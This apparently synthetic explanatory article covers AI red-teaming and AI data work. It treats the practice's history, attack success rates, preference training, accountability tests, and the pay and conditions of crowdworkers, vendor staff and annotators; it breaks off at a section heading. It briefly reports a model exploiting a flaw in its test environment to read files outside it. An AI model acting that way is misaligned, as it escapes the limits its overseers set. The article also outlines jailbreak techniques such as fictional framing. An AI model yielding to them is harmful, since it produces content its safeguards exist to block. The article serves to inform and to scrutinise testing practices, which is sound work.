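# The people who red-team AI and produce its data: their working conditions, and whether testing makes developers accountable

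## What are red-teaming, dataset production and accountability?

Red-teaming means testing a system by playing the attacker. Testers try to make the system fail or cause harm, and record what worked. The major developers of generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, took it up in earnest in 2022 and now present it as evidence that they release their products responsibly. People do much of this testing, and people also write and label the data the models learn from. It is disputed whether any of this work makes a developer answerable to anyone outside the company, and the answer depends a good deal on what "answerable" means.

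### From war games to chatbots

The idea of red-teaming is older than the name. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions the Catholic Church's Devil's Advocate, who from the thirteenth century argued against candidates for sainthood. The name is military, but histories of the practice disagree about where the colour came from. Gillespie and colleagues trace it to the Cold War, when American forces assigned some of their own members to play the Soviet enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its opponent. The Americans may have inherited this convention.

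In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending red teams against its own classified computer systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" of specialists to test their systems in much the same way. Firms had mostly threatened hackers with prosecution, but they gradually began to pay them. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were running bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

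AI red-teaming grew out of content moderation as well as security. Content moderation is the job of reviewing what people post on online platforms and removing what breaks the rules. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, traces red-teaming to both fields. Red-teaming took its method from security and much of its list of things to look for from moderation: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, child abuse, terrorism and misinformation. One important difference is that a platform moderates what its users write, whereas a chatbot's developer has to deal with text that its own product generates.

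Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In 2022 Google DeepMind used one language model to attack another, and OpenAI brought in experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2. That year Anthropic also paid crowdworkers, people who take small tasks through online platforms, to attack a chatbot. In August 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers attacked models from eight developers at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Governments adopted the term too. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, no longer in force, that required developers of the most powerful models to share their red-team results. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to disclose their adversarial testing.

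### How red-teaming differs from a benchmark and an audit

Most AI red-teaming exercises follow four steps, according to Singh and colleagues. An organiser gathers a group of people, gives them access to the model, asks them to make it behave badly, and analyses the results to fix the model and test later models. The participants usually type prompts and adapt to the replies. In one public challenge, they looked for innocent-seeming requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. A request for people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people.

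Red-teaming is one form of safety evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model does or can do, aimed at revealing its risks. Another form is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items that evaluators give to every model in the same way to get comparable scores. A chatbot accepts almost any input and can produce almost any output, so a fixed set may well miss the dangerous cases. Red-teamers can follow hunches instead of keeping to a fixed set, but their results are harder to compare because they depend on who took part, how long they had and what they thought to try. If a red team finds nothing, that may only be because nobody thought of the right test.

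Developers often summarise red-teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that get the model to produce a prohibited or harmful output. If 40 out of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 4%. This figure describes only those 1,000 attempts, and a more inventive team might get 30% from the same model.

An audit determines whether an organisation or system complies with a standard. A red team can show that a chatbot will write a threatening letter, but an audit is needed to establish whether the developer followed its own rule about fixing such failures before release. Auditors can also examine contracts, payrolls and meeting records, which no one can obtain by prompting a model.

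Some security professionals think "red-teaming" is the wrong name for what AI companies do. One of them told Singh and colleagues that much of it amounts to routine checks that teams should have run before release, while a real red team looks for what the organisation has failed to consider. Majumdar and colleagues likewise want red teams to ask, before anyone builds a system, whether the problem needs AI at all. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) instead treats AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of security red-teaming, whose practitioners can still learn from the wider field. The definition matters because a team that can only enter prompts will report only on the system's responses.

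### One category of harm, from definition to test

Dataset production is the work of deciding on, collecting, writing, labelling, checking and documenting the data that developers use to train or test models. Data work is the human labour involved. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) divides the process into stages borrowed from software engineering: requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance. Each stage involves decisions that people could record but usually don't. Decisions about harassment, for example, can affect a model throughout its development and use.

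Someone first has to define harassment, including whether it covers an insult between friends or a polite message sent forty times. Gillespie and colleagues report that AI red-teamers had to develop their own lists of harms, often while product teams were still unsure which ones to test for. The definition goes into written guidelines. Workers then write sample messages, or read existing ones, and label each as harassment or not, using their own judgement when the guidelines don't cover a case.

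Next comes training on human preferences, usually under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. By this stage the model has already learned to continue text from an enormous body of writing, abuse included. Workers now see two replies to the same prompt, say a request for help in frightening an ex-partner, and pick the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score *r*. In the standard version, the scores have to fit the workers' choices through this formula:

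P(a worker prefers reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts that workers are equally likely to choose either one. If reply A scores one point higher, the formula predicts that they will choose it about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that earn higher scores. If the workers kept choosing refusals, the chatbot learns to refuse. The rule it follows in practice on harassment therefore depends partly on the guideline and partly on the workers' combined preferences.

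Red-teamers then try to make the model produce harmful output. One asks for a threatening message and is refused, then gets it by asking for the same message as dialogue in a novel. Gillespie and colleagues write that Anthropic, in its 2022 exercise, told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". The same workers also assessed how harmful the replies were, so they did both the red-teaming and the labelling.

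A developer can pair the transcript of a successful attack with a better reply and use it to train the next version of the model, or keep it out of training and use it to test whether the attack still works on that version. Using one transcript for both purposes spoils the test, since the model has already been trained on the answer. Anthropic's crowdworkers produced a dataset of attacks, and so did the DEF CON volunteers, whose dataset became the basis of a bug bounty programme in 2024.

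Red-teaming is itself partly dataset production. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, reach the same view from 22 interviews with practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. They note that most data workers label something that already exists, such as a photograph or a post, while red-teamers provoke the event they record. Anthropic also groups the tasks together. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.8, a report on its tests of the model, the company describes engaging workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policy clauses.

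Some red-teaming produces advice and leaves no dataset behind. One practitioner, for example, told Singh and colleagues that he asks who made a model, what it will connect to and whether someone could swap it for another.

When red-teaming does produce data, tests built from that data can repeat omissions in the original definition. Suppose the first guideline overlooked a form of harassment common in one language community. Workers had no label for it, the preference comparisons rarely included it, and the test items omit it because they were drawn from earlier attacks in the listed categories. The developer can then report a low attack success rate for harassment in good faith. A red-teamer who knows that community might find the omission, provided that somebody recruits her and the instructions let her test outside the listed categories.

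### Four tests of accountability

People use "accountability" approvingly for almost any kind of decent conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens tried to restore a narrower meaning. He was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition fits any organisation. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a particular person or body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

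For an AI developer this yields four tests:

1. Can a body outside the company get the relevant information, as something the developer owes it?
2. Can that body question the developer about the information, including whether it is complete?
3. Can it pass judgement on what the developer did?
4. Can consequences follow if the judgement is bad?

Scholars disagree about the fourth test, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, because without it an actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only publish findings still counts if parliament may act on them. The obligation can come from a statute, a contract or even a self-imposed duty such as a voluntary audit, so a developer's voluntary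 promise to submit to outside testing does not automatically fail. But Bovens also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, and a promise creates only a weak obligation if the company can drop it when its finances worsen.

On this view, accountability requires transparency, but transparency alone is not enough. A developer that posts two hundred pages of test results online has not addressed any particular forum, and a reader with a follow-up question has no right to an answer. Hutchinson and colleagues make the same argument about datasets, which they describe as often "lacking in answerability". They hold that better documentation is necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

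A well-intentioned developer may employ a conscientious red team, fix everything it finds and consult affected communities beforehand, and still not have to explain its actions to anyone. Bovens treats a sense of responsibility as a virtue, and consultation as an input to decisions; accountability comes afterwards, when somebody else asks what happened. An internal red team that reports to a vice-president creates a kind of accountability, but only within the company's own hierarchy.

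### Answerable for what?

Discussions of responsible AI often conflate two kinds of conduct that a developer might have to answer for. The first is what its models do, such as helping a stalker, slandering someone, or giving a teenager dangerous advice about dieting. The second is how the company treats the people who work on the models, including those employed by a vendor (a firm that supplies data work or red-teaming) rather than by the developer itself. Gillespie and colleagues address both when they describe red-teaming as both an assessment process and a specific kind of labour.

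A developer can be accountable for its model without being accountable for how it treats its workers. If a regulator receives every red-team result and can block a release, but the contractors who wrote the attacks have no sick pay and nobody to complain to, the developer passes all four tests for its model and fails them for its workforce. The reverse would be true of a company with a strong union and secret test results. The forums also differ, since a labour inspectorate has little authority over a chatbot's replies and an AI regulator may have no power over wages. Outsourcing adds what Bovens calls the problem of many hands: when several parties contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to work out which of them should explain it.

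Still, the two kinds of conduct are connected because workers often know about both. Gillespie and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements may keep employed red-teamers from raising concerns in public, and have long kept content moderators from talking about their working conditions. A single agreement can keep flaws in both the model and the workplace hidden from any forum that might ask about them.

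## Who red-teams AI models, and on what terms?

Who recruits a red-teamer largely determines what she can say about a model and to whom. Large developers employ their own red teams, but they also invite outside experts, hire security firms, buy labour from vendors, recruit crowdworkers online and offer prizes to the public. There is little research on these people. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal for an academic workshop, Zhang, Milton and colleagues wrote that few scholars, if any, had investigated red-teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often made the practice opaque. One of them led red-teaming at OpenAI and another had founded Microsoft's AI red team, so people inside the industry shared this view.

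### Employees and invited experts

Permanent employees draw a salary from the developer and usually get the deepest access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that much of the company's internal red-teaming drew on the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and on confidential safeguard policies, neither of which outside users can see.

Employees have the most job security of anyone who red-teams AI models, but they may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request, as Gillespie and colleagues point out. Some belong to a dedicated red team, while others test models as part of a job in legal compliance or responsible AI. They tend to understand how models work, but their employers seldom ask for or reward the knowledge of languages, history, law or ethics that a tester may need to recognise a harmful reply. Employees can publish when their company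 agrees to it, as Anthropic's staff did with their 2022 red-teaming study. Speaking out without permission may breach a non-disclosure agreement.

Developers invite experts partly to fill such gaps. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI enlisted more than 50 of them. Gillespie and colleagues note that most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the corporate field that deals with abuse on online platforms, so the group was less varied than its size might suggest. They also write that such partnerships compensate experts in "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars". (API credits are prepaid use of the developer's models.)

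Later in 2023, OpenAI invited applications to a Red Teaming Network, a pool of specialists it could call on for particular projects, in fields from chemistry and child safety to linguistics and law. It promised to pay members for their time on red-teaming projects but named no rate. Members could agree their own hours, perhaps as few as five to ten a year, so an expert with another job could easily say no. OpenAI decided whom to call for each model and told applicants not to expect to test every one.

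Members of the network could still publish their own research, but the red-teaming itself came under a non-disclosure agreement and might stay confidential indefinitely. If a chemist in the network found that an unreleased model gave dangerous advice about chemistry, OpenAI would decide whether to tell the public. OpenAI said it had historically published many findings in system cards and blog posts.

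### Security firms and vendors

Much of the outside testing now goes to specialist organisations. Four private red-teaming organisations tried to jailbreak Astra, that is, to get prohibited help from it despite its safeguards. OpenAI gave them what it calls grey-box access, which shows more than a customer sees but less than an employee does. When an attempt failed, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked it, while an ordinary user would see only a refusal. They could then adjust their next attempt. They combined human attacks with automated ones, and OpenAI asked them to submit records of their attacks so that its staff could reproduce them.

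OpenAI gave some outside evaluators a different kind of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra that lacked the usual refusals, to find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking abilities.

A testing firm can decline a contract, but it has a reason not to if it depends on repeat business. OpenAI describes its relationships with the four jailbreak testers as longstanding and says that testers improve by working on several launches. An individual tester's freedom to refuse work depends on the firm that employs her. In its card, OpenAI summarises SecureBio's and Irregular's results but doesn't say whether either was free to publish a fuller account, or one that disagreed with OpenAI's.

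Data work vendors instead supply large numbers of people, often overseas, for tasks that a developer can divide into small pieces. Anthropic, for example, used data work platforms for adversarial testing of Claude Opus 4.8. The developer pays the vendor, and the vendor pays the worker. The worker has access to whatever is on the task page, and her contract with the vendor determines what she may refuse or disclose. Gillespie and colleagues write that outsourced workers have fewer legal protections and less secure jobs, so refusing a task is likely to have worse consequences for them than for an employee. They add that piecemeal outsourcing makes the labour harder to trace, which makes those protections harder to enforce.

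### Crowdworkers: the Anthropic study of 2022

The best-documented case of red-teaming by crowdworkers is in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study by Anthropic staff. They recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork.

Each attack was a conversation with a chatbot, usually up to four turns long. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end she rated her own success from 0 to 4. The researchers randomly assigned workers to models of three sizes and four types, without telling them which they were attacking. The researchers did not define "harmful" and relied on the workers' judgement.

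On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues found that people could finish at least two sets an hour, which put earnings at or above California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork participants got $20 an hour. Workers could choose topics within their tolerance for risk and decide after each set whether to do another, which gave them more freedom to refuse than an employee might have.

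The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic released as a public dataset. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them, an average of about 620 conversations each. At the Mechanical Turk rates, that is about 60 hours of work and $1,000 in pay per person. If Anthropic had paid those rates for every attack, workers would have earned between $58,000 and $74,000 in total.

The data therefore reflects fewer perspectives than the figure of 324 suggests. The group was also unrepresentative in some respects. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and only one of the 115 people who completed a demographic survey identified as Hispanic or Latino.

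The main finding was that models trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no such trend. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted a single model, because Anthropic trained its reward model on testers' choices between that model's replies.

### Volunteers and bounty hunters

More than 2,000 people red-teamed AI models at DEF CON in 2023 as unpaid volunteers. They included computer science students, security consultants and some professional red-teamers from industry. The organisers simplified the technical side so that people who couldn't program, including children, could take part. Volunteers were free to leave, so they could refuse a task without penalty.

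Gillespie and colleagues see this as evidence that a public event can bring in a wider range of people than most companies employ. They also see drawbacks. Organisers have to negotiate access with the developers, and rely on their goodwill to act on the findings. It can also be exploitative to ask people from marginalised groups to use their own experience of abuse to improve a company's product, particularly if nobody pays them.

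Bounty programmes pay red-teamers, but only for results. In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made the model answer all five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI could choose to give smaller awards for partial success. Participants had to be on a list of trusted red-teamers or pass vetting. Nobody assigned them tasks or hours, but someone who spent a month on the problem and failed had no claim to payment.

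OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications, so even participants who earned nothing could not describe what they had tried. OpenAI has another programme with open entry, the Safety Bug Bounty. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, it accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security flaws.

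Sometimes a third company runs the contest. Gray Swan, an AI security firm, relaunched its public red-teaming arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for methods of jailbreaking leading developers' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Developers can use attacks from Gray Swan's arenas in their safety reports. OpenAI tested its Astra model on a benchmark of 1,810 attacks selected from arenas held earlier in 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27% for the previous model. OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the test how many people wrote the attacks or what they earned.

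### What developers disclosed in 2026

In the Astra card, OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming used the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. For the preceding generation, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 such hours searching for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different prohibited requests. In the same summary, it described the people involved as "expert humans and external testers".

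OpenAI discloses much less about the people who did the jailbreak testing on Astra. It doesn't name the four organisations or give the number of testers, their hours, their pay or their confidentiality terms. It does name SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan, but its descriptions of their tests also leave out pay, working hours and whether SecureBio charged for its work.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does report how many experts it consulted, apparently when the number helps to explain a result. It had 12 scientists with doctorates take one biology test to provide a human baseline, surveyed 14 outside experts about risk thresholds, and invited 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop.

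A count would also help readers interpret the jailbreak result. OpenAI reports that the four organisations found no jailbreak meeting its criteria, which required an attack to get past its policies without making the model much worse at the task. That is stronger evidence if forty skilled people tried for two months than if four people tried for a week, and readers can't tell from the published account which is closer to what happened. Confidentiality might justify withholding testers' names, but it is hard to see why it would prevent OpenAI from publishing their total hours.

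Anthropic also reports outside testing in its 2026 cards. It describes internal and external red-teaming of the safeguards against hacking for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In its summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests, it reports that an external "partner", which it does not name there, saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment.

Outsiders can learn more about red-teamers' terms from developers' recruitment documents than from the reports developers publish afterwards. OpenAI's 2023 call and its 2026 bounty both state the confidentiality rules, and the bounty also states what it pays. Neither shows how much participants later earned or how long they worked. Anthropic's 2022 study remains unusually open because it includes the number of participants, their pay rates, the platforms used to recruit them and how the work was spread among them.

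### Is red-teaming going the way of content moderation?

Gillespie and colleagues argue that red-teaming work is developing much as content moderation did. Social media companies were surprised by what people posted, and acted after users and journalists complained. At first their engineers and other staff judged the material, readily noticing some harms but underestimating others, especially those faced by women and racial minorities. The companies then moved much of the work to contingent workers, and the public could not easily see their working conditions or the rules they applied. AI developers have also started with improvised rules and their own staff. Gillespie and colleagues fear that outsourcing and secrecy will follow, and want researchers to study the work before its conditions become settled.

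They describe their paper as an essay, not an empirical study. It draws on their earlier research into related kinds of work and uses no internal information from Microsoft. All four work for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft develops AI and has its own red team. The paper's argument hardly flatters their employer, but it gives readers no evidence from the workplace its authors might have been best placed to examine.

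The evidence for a shift to overseas vendors is also weak. Gillespie and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 exercise directly after describing that shift, but all the workers in the exercise were in the United States, and Anthropic recruited most of them itself through Mechanical Turk. The Opus 4.8 disclosure is better evidence that adversarial testing has become a regular part of data work platforms' business, though it doesn't show how much of the testing happens on those platforms.

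The comparison with outsourced moderators fits expert red-teamers poorly. A virologist who tests a model for ten hours a year has another income and skills that are hard to replace, so she can turn down a project or ask for better terms. A moderator depends on the job and has to work through whatever users have posted. A developer may also need only a few very good attackers, and have little reason to build a workforce on the scale of moderation, because it can reuse a successful jailbreak on each later model, as OpenAI did with Astra. In moderation, every new batch of posts may need someone to judge it.

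Experts share some of the moderators' disadvantages. Many of them have signed non-disclosure agreements, they can't make a developer act on what they find, and they may hesitate to criticise a company that decides whether to invite them back.

The comparison with moderators works much better for people who write attacks through a vendor as one task among many. Both groups are easy to replace, have little contact with the company that sets the rules, and routinely handle disturbing material. The vendor workers' pay is likely to follow the going rate for data work rather than the price of a rare jailbreak. That rate can be very low. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic for a small fraction of what Anthropic's American crowdworkers earned.

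## What are the pay and conditions of people who produce AI data?

Pay for producing AI data ranges from a few cents a task to $400 an hour. The workers include annotators in Nairobi offices, American parents who rate search results while a child naps, and lawyers who grade chatbots' answers. Most work for a vendor, and many never learn which developer wanted the data. Researchers and reporters have found insecure work and unpaid time at every pay level they have examined.

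### From developer to vendor to worker

A developer usually specifies the data it wants and buys the labour from a vendor. Some vendors are business process outsourcing firms, which typically employ people or put them on contracts to serve a client. Others are crowdwork platforms, which offer tasks online to a large pool of independent contractors and pay by the task or project. Appen, which operates in both ways, employed about 1,400 data workers at a site in the Philippines in 2024 and claims a "global crowd" of more than a million freelancers.

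In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva mapped these relationships in March 2026 for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies. She used news reports, union statements and company publications to identify at least 30 vendors that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely name their vendors. Silva worked from public sources, not the contracts, so her evidence about prices and deadlines is indirect. Much of it comes from the business risks that vendors disclose and from what happened when a large client left.

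Vendors often depend on very few clients. One client can provide between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the client spreads its work over many vendors and can move it. Google supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue until 2024, when it ended the contract. A year earlier, American workers on the project had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The timing alone doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the rise. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would use new suppliers. Appen then cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees. Nobody has published the number of freelancers who lost work.

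Workers can also lose work when a vendor's ownership changes. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest data vendors. Google soon cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's plans, and other clients followed. A month later Scale announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told SOMO that no evidence linked Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

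Clients influence pay on open platforms too. For its 2022 red-teaming study, Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers enough to earn about $15 an hour, whereas UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that the platform's median wage is $1.77 an hour. Both figures are for the same platform, so the difference came largely from what clients chose to offer.

Other companies may stand between the vendor and the worker. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity, describes how GlobalLogic employs some of the raters on its Google projects itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. The staffing firms' temporary employees get no paid holidays, and the firms' contractors get no paid time off, not even sick leave. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* describes a longer chain, in which an American company turns to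 a Chinese platform that subcontracts to a Japanese one.

Each extra contract puts another company between the developer and an employer's legal duties. Google and Meta have argued in legal disputes that their vendors are responsible for the workers. If the vendor treats a worker in the United States as an independent contractor, she has no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries at work. Workers elsewhere may have even less legal protection. AFP reports that Kenya has no law regulating data annotation. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes many data workers in Asia and Africa who lack written terms of employment.

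Workers who sign a contract may not have a copy of it. Oyange (2026), a member of the African Content Moderators Union, and several co-authors used European data protection law to obtain employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements that outsourcing firms had never given to moderators in Kenya and Nigeria. Without these documents, workers can hardly tell what each company owes them.

Developers could require data vendors to meet labour standards before buying from them. Amazon screens the data vendors on its cloud marketplace for security and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no indication that it checks working conditions.

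### From application to suspension

Work on a platform usually starts with an online job advert. Between mid-March and mid-July 2025, journalists supported by the Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 adverts from one vendor, Mindrift. In these adverts, Mindrift promised flexible, paid freelance work but left out that it did not guarantee any. Many people who finished signing up then waited weeks or months without a task.

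Applicants often have to pass an interview or a test. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an investigation by The Verge and New York magazine, describes the experience of a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She applied to Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals, and was interviewed by an AI voice called Melvin. Before starting, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Other vendors set qualification tests. In the American survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 53% of respondents said they weren't paid for time spent on such tests, and someone who passes may still get no work.

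Once a worker qualifies, the platform's software typically matches her with tasks based on her ratings and profile, as Asian Labour Review's *The Human Cost of Training AI* explains. This is part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, score or dismiss workers. She might compare two search results, write a question for a chatbot or check a reply for errors. Often she has a time limit and isn't told who the client is. Katya's managers, for example, spoke only of "the client".

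A task's time limit can determine pay. A worker for the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. He said that if he took ten minutes, he would be paid for five. A former worker on the platform Outlier had two hours to make an AI model fail, a red-teaming task the platform called adversarial probing. If he didn't succeed in that time, he was paid nothing.

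A reviewer or a program then scores the work. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, workers may not know which of the two scored them and have little chance to appeal. Only 14% of the American respondents found the measures they had to meet completely clear. One Outlier worker with expertise in business said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down his answer. Managers told him to do more tasks to raise his average rather than pursue an appeal.

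A low score or an automated flag can cut off access to work. In the American survey, 31% of respondents said a vendor had suspended them, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of community guidelines and got what looked like a template email when he asked why. A manager who knew him eventually had the account restored, and the worker concluded that software had flagged it without good reason. Platforms have a reason to say little about suspensions, since details could help scammers avoid detection, but honest workers then can't tell what to correct or contest.

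### The American survey and effective hourly pay

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. People with a grievance or a link to the union were probably more likely to see it and reply. The largest groups worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, so conditions at a few vendors weigh heavily in the results. Nobody has a list of all American data workers from which to draw a random sample, so the survey can't show how common any problem is among them.

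The workers who answered the survey earned a median of $15 an hour and worked a median of 29 paid hours a week, equivalent to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food and medical care. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and fewer than half lived on their data job alone.

Respondents also spent a good deal of time waiting. Two-thirds waited at their computers for at least three hours a week for tasks to appear, and 26% waited for more than eight. Only 30% said they received pay for such time. Its effect on wages is easy to calculate:

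effective hourly pay = total earnings / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A worker with the median wage and median hours earns 29 × $15 = $435 a week. If she also waits three hours without pay, she effectively earns $435 / 32 = $13.59 an hour. With eight unpaid hours instead of three, she earns $11.76 an hour, 22% below her official wage. Spending two more unpaid hours failing to break a model lowers this to $11.15.

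One worker in the survey, who lived in Missouri, gave the state's minimum wage as $13.75 an hour. All three results are below that, though whether an employer must legally pay for waiting depends on the worker's status and on how free she is to do something else. The example also combines answers from different people. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked respondents whether they had ever calculated their effective pay. Only 22 had, and 73% of those believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

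### What Fairwork's ratings measure

Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, covers more countries. It scores companies out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It awards a point only when it finds enough evidence that a company meets the standard, so a company may miss a point because it fell short or because Fairwork lacked evidence.

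Fairwork (2025) scored 16 online platforms in *Cloudwork Ratings 2025*, the latest report in its series, using survey responses from 776 workers in 100 countries. Mechanical Turk and Microworkers got 0, Clickworker 1, Scale AI's platform Remotasks 2, Appen 3 and Prolific 5. Three platforms scored 8, but they mainly sell translation or other freelance services, so their scores are weak evidence about AI data work. Fairwork could confirm that most workers earned at least their local minimum wage on only four of the 16 platforms.

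Fairwork recruited all its respondents for 11 platforms through the platforms themselves. For the others, it used social media groups, workers' forums, or contacts and messages that management supplied. It did not aim for a representative sample. Respondents needed at least a month's experience, which excluded people who gave up after a few weeks of unpaid tests and empty task lists. Platforms can also raise their scores quickly by changing their written rules. The Egyptian platform Elharefa went from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms of service, but the rating alone can't show how much its workers' conditions changed in practice.

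Fairwork has also examined individual data vendors in more depth. Fairwork (2025) gave 3 out of 10 to Sama, which has about 3,000 workers in Kenya and 300 in Uganda. Sama took part but refused to allow site visits or a company-wide survey, so the researchers found 32 current and recent workers through unions, academics and a public call. At Appen's Philippine site, management allowed a visit and advertised the survey, which drew 129 responses, about 9% of the workforce. Fairwork (2025) interviewed 14 workers there and scored the site 4 out of 10. The one-point gap means little, because workers who come through a union may have more complaints than workers who answer a survey advertised by their employer, and may also be less afraid to voice them.

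Sama and Appen both paid more than the legal minimum, but Fairwork could not confirm that either paid a living wage, enough for a basic but decent standard of living. The disagreement is partly over how to calculate a living wage. Sama left dependants out of its estimate of food costs. Appen argued that the Philippine living wage figure should apply to a whole family, which may have several earners, but the foundation that publishes the figure recommended applying it to each worker. In the Appen survey, 57% of respondents worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs.

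Job security was weak at Sama as well. The company now matches contracts to the length of a project, but it offers no permanent contracts, even after several years of work. Workers wait between contracts without wages or benefits, a practice they call "benching". Some told Fairwork that fear of benching made them work longer hours and kept them from raising problems.

The newest evaluation, Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026), covers Tinkogroup, a small Estonian company with about 55 contractors, mostly in Ukraine. Fairwork received 23 survey responses, interviewed eight of those workers and published no score. Tinkogroup pays applicants for its test assignments, which many larger vendors don't do. New workers must sign a non-disclosure agreement, but their work agreement is only verbal for the first two months. Nobody gets paid leave, and some people who have worked there for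 more than three years are still independent contractors.

### Kenya since the 2023 *Time* report

Much of the public debate about this work began with Billy Perrigo's January 2023 report in *Time*. He found that Sama workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for toxic text. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said the rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality checks.

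Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023 and now produces data for self-driving cars, retail, farming and generative AI, among other uses. Fairwork first assessed the company in 2023 and awarded it no points, then raised the score to 5 after Sama made or promised 24 changes. By 2025 there was too little evidence that Sama had carried out seven of them, and the score fell to 3. The company had stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software, and it provided private health insurance to workers on fixed-term contracts. During the second assessment it also agreed to pay for compulsory meetings and for other required tasks that some workers had been doing unpaid.

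Wages have changed less. In August 2025 Sama raised its minimum salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, or about $238. On a 40-hour week that is roughly $1.38 an hour, within the range Perrigo reported. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Perrigo reported take-home pay on one project and the new figure is a company-wide minimum. Still, there is no sign in them that the AI boom has much improved pay for Sama's lowest-paid workers.

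### The professional tier

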